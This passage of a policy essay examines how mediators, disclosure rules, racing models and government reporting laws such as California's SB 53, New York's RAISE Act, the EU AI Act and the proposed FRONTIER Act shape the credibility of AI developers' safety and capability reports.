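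Fey and Ramsay apply this to international institutions whose members report on themselves. Similarly, an AI body that only collected and circulated developers' safety statements would not make those statements more credible. However, their proof concerns things like a country's willingness to fight, which the country cannot document. A body that can read logs, run its own tests or punish lies can do more. Fey and Ramsay's example of a useful go-between is Robert Gates, who brought American intelligence and the results of war games to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis.

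A go-between with good information may still have a reason to misreport it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a mediator who tells one country whether the other is likely to fight. In the main example, the first country holds 60% of what the two are disputing and would have a 40% chance of winning a war. It thinks its opponent is equally likely to accept the present division or fight over it. The mediator's information about the opponent's intentions is right 60% of the time.

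A warning that the opponent will fight leads the first country to offer more, which makes war less likely whatever tip the mediator has received. A mediator who only wants peace will therefore always give the warning, so the first country learns nothing from it. The country has more reason to believe a mediator on its side, who would like it to keep as much as possible and would recommend a concession only if one seemed necessary. But the bias must not be too strong, because a mediator who cared more about holding out than the country itself did would hide a real danger.

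Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and they did not believe him. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, while Russian officials were warning that NATO might invade. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Two cases are not enough to prove the point, and Kydd acknowledges another account of the second, in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the threat of invasion was unimportant. But the reasoning applies easily to AI. If Alder were warned that its regulator was about to suspend its licence, it would take the warning more seriously from its own trade association than from a group campaigning for the suspension.

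Go-betweens are also asked to vouch for people, where bias does more harm. Suppose Alder would pause a risky training run if it believed that a rival, Birch, would pause too. A go-between has looked into Birch and thinks there is a 40% chance that it will keep its word. The go-between values a joint pause at 10 points and no pause at 0. If it doesn't mind Birch secretly carrying on while Alder pauses, vouching for Birch is worth 4 points to it, so it will vouch. It would vouch for anyone, so Alder should ignore it. But if it counts Birch's cheating as a loss of 10 points, vouching is worth 4 − 6 = −2 points, and it will warn Alder instead.

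Kydd (2005) showed in *The Honest Broker* that, in a single encounter, both sides can believe a mediator only if it would prefer no deal to either side exploiting the other. A mediator that favours one side fails this test, and so does one that cares only about getting an agreement. The second failure is a problem for any AI body set up simply to promote cooperation.

Concern for its reputation can make a less suitable go-between honest. Suppose nobody will hire a go-between again once it has vouched for a cheat. In the example, the go-between that doesn't mind Birch cheating will give an honest warning if its future work is worth more than about 6.7 points. If it favoured Birch, and gained 5 points whenever Birch got away with cheating, its future work would have to be worth more than about 11.7 points. Kydd (2006), the published version of the theory, concludes that reputation can overcome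 a limited amount of bias. Too much concern for reputation is also a problem, because a go-between never loses future work by refusing to vouch. One that thought Birch 90% reliable would still refuse if its future work were worth more than 90 points.

Permanent bodies therefore have an advantage over famous individuals. Kydd contrasts United Nations mediators, who expect more work, with President Clinton, who had a great deal to gain from an Israeli-Palestinian agreement in 2000 and little prospect of mediating anything as important again.

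In an earlier draft of his first paper, Kydd (2002) argued that a party might accept a go-between who favours the other side because refusing would look like an attempt to hide weakness. This depends on how others interpret a refusal. If they take it as a sign of confidence, the pressure to accept disappears, much as the cleanest restaurants in Arizona saw no need to post their grades.

### Making honest reports more useful

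An institution can also improve reports that everyone already believes. Shared definitions are the easiest way to start. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at simulated break-ins. If Alder gives the model one attempt at each task, Alder will report a success rate of about 20%. If Birch gives the same model five attempts at each task and counts any success, Birch will report about 67%, if the attempts are independent. Both reports are accurate, but a regulator who compared them would think Birch's model far more dangerous.

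A standard form makes omissions easier to see, because an empty box is more obvious than a test left out of a report the developer wrote itself. The form could also require developers to choose between "we did not run this test" and "we ran it and will not give the result". Developers with bad results could then no longer pass as developers that had not run the test, at least if lying about this carried a penalty.

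Independent repetition can reduce errors caused by chance and by mistakes in the method. If Alder's forty break-ins were independent trials, its score of nineteen would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Running 160 trials instead would halve that. More trials won't correct a broken test or a badly configured model, so somebody else needs to set the test up separately. Even that won't help if both teams use the same unsuitable tasks.

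An institution that receives reports from several parties can check them against each other. When a developer's agent breaks into another company's system, as happened at Hugging Face, both companies have logs of the same event, which makes lying riskier. In the earlier example of fines, a lie was worth $50 million to Alder, and a regulator with a 10% chance of catching it needed a penalty of more than $500 million. If the other company's report would independently expose half of such lies, the chance of detection would rise to 55%, and a penalty of about $91 million would be enough. But the check fails if both companies would rather keep the event quiet and can agree on a story.

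Comparing reports also helps when they describe different events. Suppose most developers report about 20 near misses for every million hours that their agents run, and one developer reports only one per million hours. That company might be unusually safe, or it might not be looking for near misses. An inspector can't tell which from the figures, but has a reason to inspect that company first.

None of this works if people find reporting a waste of time. Milgrom and colleagues' condition that an award must cover the cost of complaining applies to every kind of report, though the reward doesn't have to be money. An engineer who spends a day documenting a near miss might receive a list of similar cases at other companies and a fix that worked there. Feedback can also improve the engineer's next report by showing which details were missing.

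### Power behind the institution

All of this assumes that institutions can change what powerful members do. Mearsheimer (1994) denied this in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He is a leading realist, meaning he sees world politics mainly as a competition for power between states. He argued that the strongest states design institutions to serve their own interests and obey them only while the institutions serve those interests, so an institution's apparent influence is really that of the states behind it.

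Mearsheimer also thought Keohane and his followers had worried too much about cheating and too little about relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more, because the rival could use its advantage later.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accepted that states create institutions out of self-interest and that power affects how institutions work. But they asked why governments would keep investing in institutions that made no difference, and were unconvinced by Mearsheimer's suggestion that American policymakers simply found realism distasteful. They argued that an institution can ease worries about relative gains by showing its members how the gains are being divided. They also accused Mearsheimer of treating realism as correct whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

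Evidence that institutions cause cooperation is often inconclusive, because states tend to set them up where they already want to cooperate.

On information, Mearsheimer is most persuasive about what an institution gets to examine. A government that funds an AI testing body can keep it away from military systems, or direct it towards foreign models. But his argument doesn't show that the body's findings are useless. The authorities who controlled entry to the Champagne fairs had power and an interest in the trade, yet a merchant could still learn something from their decision to admit his partner.

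Kydd's work suggests that a body that depends on a powerful sponsor is more believable when its findings go against that sponsor. Officials in Beijing would learn little if an American testing body called a Chinese model dangerous, since they would expect it to say so, but they would have more reason to believe it if it called an American model dangerous. Outsiders therefore have little evidence that such a body is independent if it has never embarrassed its sponsor.

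Relative gains are a harder problem, and better records do not always help. Keohane and Martin's reply works well when the figures show that both sides are gaining about equally. When they show one side pulling ahead, the other may stop sharing. It may already fear that revealing its position will weaken it in later negotiations. International bodies can offer confidential channels, but a state worried about its rival's progress will still want to know who is ahead.

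## When knowing a rival's capabilities makes an AI race safer or more dangerous

A developer that learns how far a rival has got may feel safe enough to slow down, or it may see that the race is close and cut corners to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams trade safety for speed, the fastest team always wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. They compared three conditions: teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When the teams badly wanted to beat each other, disaster could be more likely if they knew everyone's capability than if they knew only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes this as an information hazard, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress leads players to skimp on safety.

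The finding that secrecy is safer than openness depends on the assumption that the fastest team always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins and found that openness can then be safer.

### Close races and lopsided ones

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability that reflects factors such as its wealth, then chooses a safety effort between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety effort. A state with a performance lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, so the outcome is almost entirely chance. The same lead wins 65% of the time if *m* is 6, and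 88% if *m* is 20.

The winner then uses the technology. A winner that chose a safety effort of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus the *enmity* between them, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much each minds losing.

Openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the lead. Both effects are easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9. If both states know that one of them leads by 0.9 or more, the laggard would rather lose than take the risks needed to catch up, and the leader chooses full safety. If they know the lead is only 0.09, the laggard cuts its safety effort to 0.01 and the leader has to cut its own to 0.1 to stay in front, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

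When each state knows only its own capability, it cannot react to how close its rival is. Stronger states choose more safety because they will probably win anyway, so the danger comes from races between two weak states.

If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 3 and enmity stays at 0.9, the model's formulas give a 27% chance of disaster when both capabilities are public and a 13% chance when each state knows only its own. Disaster is more likely with public knowledge because close races are fairly common, while races between two weak states are rare. If the range doubles, the figures fall to 14% and 3%.

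A state that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway, so in this example both states choose full safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but a developer could hardly remain ignorant of its own capability without giving up testing.

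Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is riskier can depend on how much luck matters. In a simulation with capabilities from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public knowledge riskier when *m* was above about 6 and private knowledge riskier below that, where luck matters more. In a close race that depends heavily on luck, cutting safety slightly hardly improves a state's odds of winning, so rivals who know they are evenly matched have less reason to do it. Weak states that do not know how they compare are slower to become careful, and they win more often because of luck.

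Whether openness about AI capabilities is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether a small lead settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter a lot early in a field and much less when a new technology improves on an old one. Most new AI models improve on earlier ones, which suggests that a small lead is likely to decide the race. But a company that releases a similar model a few months late can still sell it, so it may lose less by coming second than a state would in the most dangerous cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues analyze. That could change if the first system able to automate AI research gave its owner a lasting lead.

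Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work and of how long it would take to build. Spending grew enormously, and the Americans later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A disclosure rule that made an AI race safer early on might make it more dangerous near the end.

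Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of openness with other cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. In the late 1950s, by contrast, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only 4.

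These cases show that the model's effects are possible, but they were chosen to fit the model. The missile race is also an awkward example of secrecy, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans were reacting partly to unverified boasts, and verifiable disclosure of the true number of missiles might have calmed them.

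The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is optimistic for AI because a company in second place can also run dangerous experiments. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause a disaster too, disaster became more likely under all three conditions. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious.

### Why secrecy is hard to keep

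Rivals might agree not to publish their capabilities if public knowledge of them is dangerous in a close race, but a strong party often gains by proving its strength. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak, but an AI adviser knows and can prove it. When the defender is strong, the adviser does so and the attacker stays away, so the attacker can take silence as a sign of weakness. Averaged over strong and weak defenders, the defender does worse than it would with no adviser.

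Unraveling happens here too, but with a worse result. If a leading AI developer published its scores, it would reveal that every silent competitor was behind, and might provoke some of them into cutting corners. In the paper's game, the defender would be better off if the adviser could commit to silence before learning the answer. For AI companies, that would mean agreeing on what to keep confidential before anyone had seen the test results.

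### How quickly a rival would notice

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

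In the models above, each side acts once and no agreement is possible, so learning about a rival can only make a player more or less reckless. But when two companies both want to slow down, each needs to know whether the other is still holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how soon each would have to find out that the other had stopped.

In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents the level of AI capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1. While the more capable of the two firms' deployed AI systems is above the threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, at a rate called the *hazard*. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability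 at rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, *b*. The firms can avoid all risk by *pacing*, which means developing only as fast as the safety threshold rises.

A firm deploys each model a fixed time *L* after building it. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed, so *L* is the monitoring lag. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore goes unnoticed for a time *L* and builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). The rival then starts racing too, but it never closes the gap.

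For a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh prove three results:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, because each would rather race even if its rival responded almost immediately.
- If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) but below (1 − *g*)*a*, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than a critical length.
- If the hazard is (1 − *g*)*a* or more, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival that never reacts.

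When the hazard rises as capabilities get further ahead of safety, the paper uses an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as unattractive as the rising hazard does. The critical-lag result then also requires the highest possible hazard to be below (1 − *g*)*a*.

The critical lag comes from comparing two payoffs. Let *h* be the constant hazard and *r* the rate at which firms discount future profits. For a firm that secretly starts racing, the payoff is

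*B*(*L*) = 1/*k* − e^(−*kL*) × (1/*k* − 1/*n*),

where *k* = *r* − *a* + *bg* + *h* and *n* = *r* − *a* + *b* + *h*. If both firms pace forever, each gets

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

Both payoffs are multiples of a firm's rate of profit at the start. Pacing survives as long as *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5. With a hazard of 0.2, *k* is 0.3 and *n* is 0.5. The payoff from secretly racing is 2.0 with no lag, about 2.35 with a lag of 1 and about 2.60 with a lag of 2. It passes 2.5 at a lag of about 1.57, so pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than that. At the critical lag, a cheat would gain a permanent lead of about 0.78, which would keep its profits about 37% higher than if its rival had drawn level.

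With a hazard of 0.15, the critical lag falls to about 0.68. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 0.25 | 3.05 |
| 0.30 or more | Any |

Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous, because fear of disaster also discourages racing and less depends on fear of detection. If the firms in this example believe the hazard is below 0.10, even very fast monitoring will not stop them racing. Monitoring rivals therefore matters most at middling levels of danger. Evidence about the danger might help more than evidence about each other. In the example, convincing both firms that the hazard was 0.20 rather than 0.15 would more than double the lag they could tolerate.

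Faster safety research has a similar effect. If the hazard is 0.20 and the speed of the safety threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the critical lag grows from 1.57 to about 3.27. Racing then gains less over pacing, because pacing is faster than before.

Shortening the lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag. If each firm expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down alone, so they would still need a way to agree to slow down together.

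Nobody has measured the parameters for real AI companies, but the lag is partly observable. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Future lags could be longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with specialists about what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only four expected public deployment. One interviewee called keeping them internal a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information.

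A competitor need not wait for a release to learn what a rival can do if someone it trusts can examine the rival's internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag or remove it. The evaluation organisation METR has had some access of this kind, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, an evaluator shortens the lag only if the rival learns the result, so a competitor cannot use a confidential finding to decide whether to keep pacing.

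### When faster monitoring backfires

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If the rival instead finds out immediately, the technology goes no further than the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival had frozen its own progress. Each firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will follow.

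If each firm learns too slowly what its rival is doing, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival noticed, and the danger would remain because the rival would keep advancing. If firms learn fast enough, both always stop eventually, but they overshoot because each prefers the other to stop first. As the average delay gets shorter, the possible overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

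These results assume that each firm believes its rival will act in its own interest. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks the other might be reckless and never stop. With moderate trust, two sensible firms could still stop together at an agreed date. With faster monitoring, each firm is tempted to break that agreement and continue until it sees its rival stop. If both do this, neither stops. When monitoring is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a sensible rival would follow almost immediately.

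In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. If news takes an average of 3 units of time to arrive, stopping together is possible. If the average is 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is 0.5, sensible firms can stop first without losing too much, although there is still some risk that both will keep racing.

This is the most direct argument against making AI development more transparent one step at a time, but it applies only to a narrow range of beliefs. With the paper's other numbers unchanged, faster monitoring does this harm only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is sensible between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster monitoring does not destroy cooperation, and below it, the firms already could not stop together. Two companies whose chief executives both say they would like to slow down probably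 trust each other more than this, but two hostile governments might not.

The two Fudenberg and Koh papers and the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues are compatible because they concern different facts. A company can be provoked to speed up by learning that a rival is one step behind, but it has one less reason to speed up if it learns that the rival has kept its promise to slow down. It may therefore be safer to confirm that every company is below an agreed limit than to publish each company's exact score. This only helps if the confirmation does not reveal who is closest to the limit.

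### What people do when they can see the race

These models predict how calculating players behave, and there is little direct evidence about real ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or Unsafe and advance 1.5 steps with higher immediate pay. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

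The researchers predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest models, other things being equal. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

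That pattern fits the fear that developers who learn of a competitor's recklessness will become reckless too. But every player could respond to the opponent's previous move, and no group raced without information about the opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have been safer. Players who cannot see a rival's progress might imagine the worst and take even more risks. The gap between players could also grow by only half a step per round, so the experiment is weak evidence about how players behave when they know they cannot catch up.

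### More rivals, an uncertain threshold and bad measurements

More than two firms are racing to build AI. Fudenberg and Koh argue that any number of firms would stop by the same point if each could see the others perfectly, because the last firm still racing would prefer to stop and the others can foresee this. Their results for delayed news cover only two firms. With more firms, the hardest one to observe probably matters most. In the example where the critical lag is 1.57 units of time, if four developers reveal their progress within 0.2 units and a fifth takes 2, the fifth could still gain by secretly racing. The other four might then refuse to hold back, however well they can see each other.

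A more serious weakness is that both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how much capability current safety methods can handle. If one firm honestly believes that the threshold is rising at 0.6 and its competitor believes 0.5, the competitor would think the first firm was cheating and start racing. The two could allow for some disagreement, but a firm that really was cheating could take advantage of that. If they ignored any lead below 0.2, a racing firm would gain roughly another 0.4 units of time before its rival reacted, which is about a quarter of the critical lag of 1.57. An institution that set one agreed threshold, even a rather arbitrary one, would leave less room for such cheating.

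The model also assumes that a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. But an undeployed system can already cause harm, through theft or its developer's own use, so secret racing might be dangerous sooner than the model assumes, which would make cheating less attractive. A secret system that speeds up its developer's research would also bring benefits before release, which would make cheating more attractive. The net effect could increase or decrease the critical lag.

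Finally, in these models, whatever a rival learns is true. In practice, a developer might deliberately understate its progress, and the lag would then last until somebody discovers the lie rather than until the next report. Honest developers can also be wrong about their own systems. Charnock and colleagues note that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased AI systems may be especially hard to assess, and those are the systems that matter for the lag.

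Measurement errors are particularly dangerous when rivals respond to apparent cheating by racing forever, as they do in the model with a critical lag. Suppose two companies exchange honest reports every month, and each month there is a 2% chance that an error makes one of them look like a cheat. The chance of at least one false alarm within two years would be about 38%. If they exchanged reports every week with the same error rate, it would rise to about 88%. More frequent reports would catch a real cheat sooner, but the companies would also need a way to recheck a surprising result before either reacted.

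## Capability reports to governments and government testing

A competitor can only estimate a developer's progress or rely on what the developer chooses to reveal, but a government can order the developer to report and fine it for lying. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force that do this for frontier models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

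### What developers must file

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved.

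SB 53 also covers models that never leave the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The public does not see these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely. Filings go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where large developers must also register.

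The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing it, or of learning that a model will, so officials can hear about a model before training ends. Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed at least the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Under the Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has already sent an interim version.

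| Law | Who receives reports | Model report due | What the public sees | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, for internal use | By release | Framework and model report, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | By release | Framework and model report, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
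| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | By release, with a short extension | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws give the public more information than the European one does, but give officials less. In California, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, as long as it describes the type of redaction, gives a reason and keeps the original for five years. It doesn't have to send the original to anyone, so officials read the same redacted model report as the public. The EU's AI Office gets the full version unless national security law prevents it.

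The two systems also treat omissions differently. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The EU can also fine a developer for an incomplete answer to a formal request for information, which makes it riskier to leave out a bad test result.

### What a $1 million fine deters

With a one-in-ten chance of detection, it would take a penalty of more than $500 million to deter Alder from telling a lie worth $50 million about its break-in test. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of that. At the same chance of detection, the fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000, and even if the state caught every lie, it would deter only those worth less than $1 million. The attorney general could perhaps charge Alder with several violations at once, but would need to prove about 500 to reach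 $500 million. Almost all the deterrence therefore has to come from other consequences of the lie coming out, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers and investors. Those losses might be large enough to deter a company that is raising money, but they also depend on somebody discovering the lie.

The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. If Alder had an annual turnover of €10 billion, it could face a fine of up to €300 million, which would deter a lie worth €50 million if the chance of detection were above one in six. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of detection would need to be higher in practice.

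### Trust but verify

SB 53 takes its approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an ethos of "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting this idea into practice. The guide describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy because AI changes so fast, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing the evidence that later rules will need.

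Developers are trusted to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, but they must then disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are supposed to verify this by testing the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their safeguards work.

So far California can check that developers publish what the law requires much better than it can check that what they publish is accurate. Officials can see whether a framework covers every topic the law lists, whether a model report appeared on time, and whether it describes the tests the framework promised. They may hear from employees, whom SB 53 protects when they report catastrophic dangers. If the attorney general sues, a court can make the developer hand over documents. But SB 53 gives no state office the right to run a model or to see the logs behind a score, and it doesn't require an outside audit.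 If Alder reported five break-ins, California would have nothing to check that number against unless an employee came forward or something went wrong in public.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap. They say California will need a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also expect early administrative decisions, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, to shape the results for years. The level of detail matters a great deal for credibility, because officials who insisted on specific commitments could counter companies' incentive to draft vaguely and would have something to enforce.

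The Carnegie report draws on people close to the parties it discusses. One member of its writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but they are not disinterested judges of how strict the law should be.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states legislating without one. The main federal proposal on frontier models began in June as part of a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill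 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from SB 53 but would give officials more information. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer that released a model only under confidentiality obligations, for security reasons, could delay publishing its report but would still have to give it to the Under Secretary by the time of that release. Developers would also have to send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule, whereas in California the developer can set a different schedule itself.

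The bill would ban knowingly inaccurate statements in model reports, and statements that knowingly "convey a false impression". The maximum fine would be $1 million for each day a violation continued. A false report left uncorrected for a year could cost Alder $365 million, enough to deter the $50 million lie if the chance of detection were above about 14%. Annual outside audits would raise that chance.

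The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This power would make reports more useful, because officials could act on them, but it would also give developers another reason to play down risks.

States might have lost their own reporting laws in exchange. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The bill was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law.

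Trahan changed course on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her bill, according to a new summary, would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures about, and audits of, AI systems that help build their successors. A bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next, when Democrats will control both chambers.

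Industry groups object to having several rulebooks. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the panel Keith covered that states could end up defining AI products differently. Reports written to different definitions would also be harder to compare. On the other hand, if a developer files similar reports with California, New York and Washington, three offices have a chance to notice any inconsistencies between them.

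### What government testers get to see

A government that tests a model itself can rely less on the developer's report. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up an institute to do this in 2023. The American institute, in the Department of Commerce, has been renamed twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is called the AI Security Institute.

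Both depend on agreements with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the British institute has similar voluntary arrangements. In September 2025, the two companies said they had given government testers more access than customers get, including versions of models without the usual safeguards and unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. This lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would normally block, and look for ways around the safeguards.

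In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as ArcaMax reported. Developers could still decline a review. The European Commission has more formal power. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to fine a developer that refuses.

A testing institute that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason to be discreet. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers which results the two institutes should share with their counterparts abroad. She warns that companies that lose trust in an institute may stop giving it information, and that an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask for. She would share testing standards and definitions of incidents by default, decide case by case whether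 to share results for models already on the market, and generally withhold pre-release results. She would also decide case by case on detailed test methods, because instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would help someone who wanted to use them.

In late 2024 the two institutes published joint test results for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1, covering areas such as biology and cyberattacks. The British institute still publishes selected findings, but it has said from the start that it does not aim to certify any model as safe. A company can fairly say that the institute tested its model, but the public may take this as a stronger endorsement than it is.

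### Who controls the American testers

Congress did not create CAISI, so the administration can reorganise it without asking Congress. The June discussion draft would have established the center in law. The White House has taken a growing interest in its work.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed sources, reported in June that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the executive order. The White House had also made the centre withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In April, the White House had asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. Some officials attributed the request to a feud between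 the administration and Anthropic. Testing continued internally. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together.

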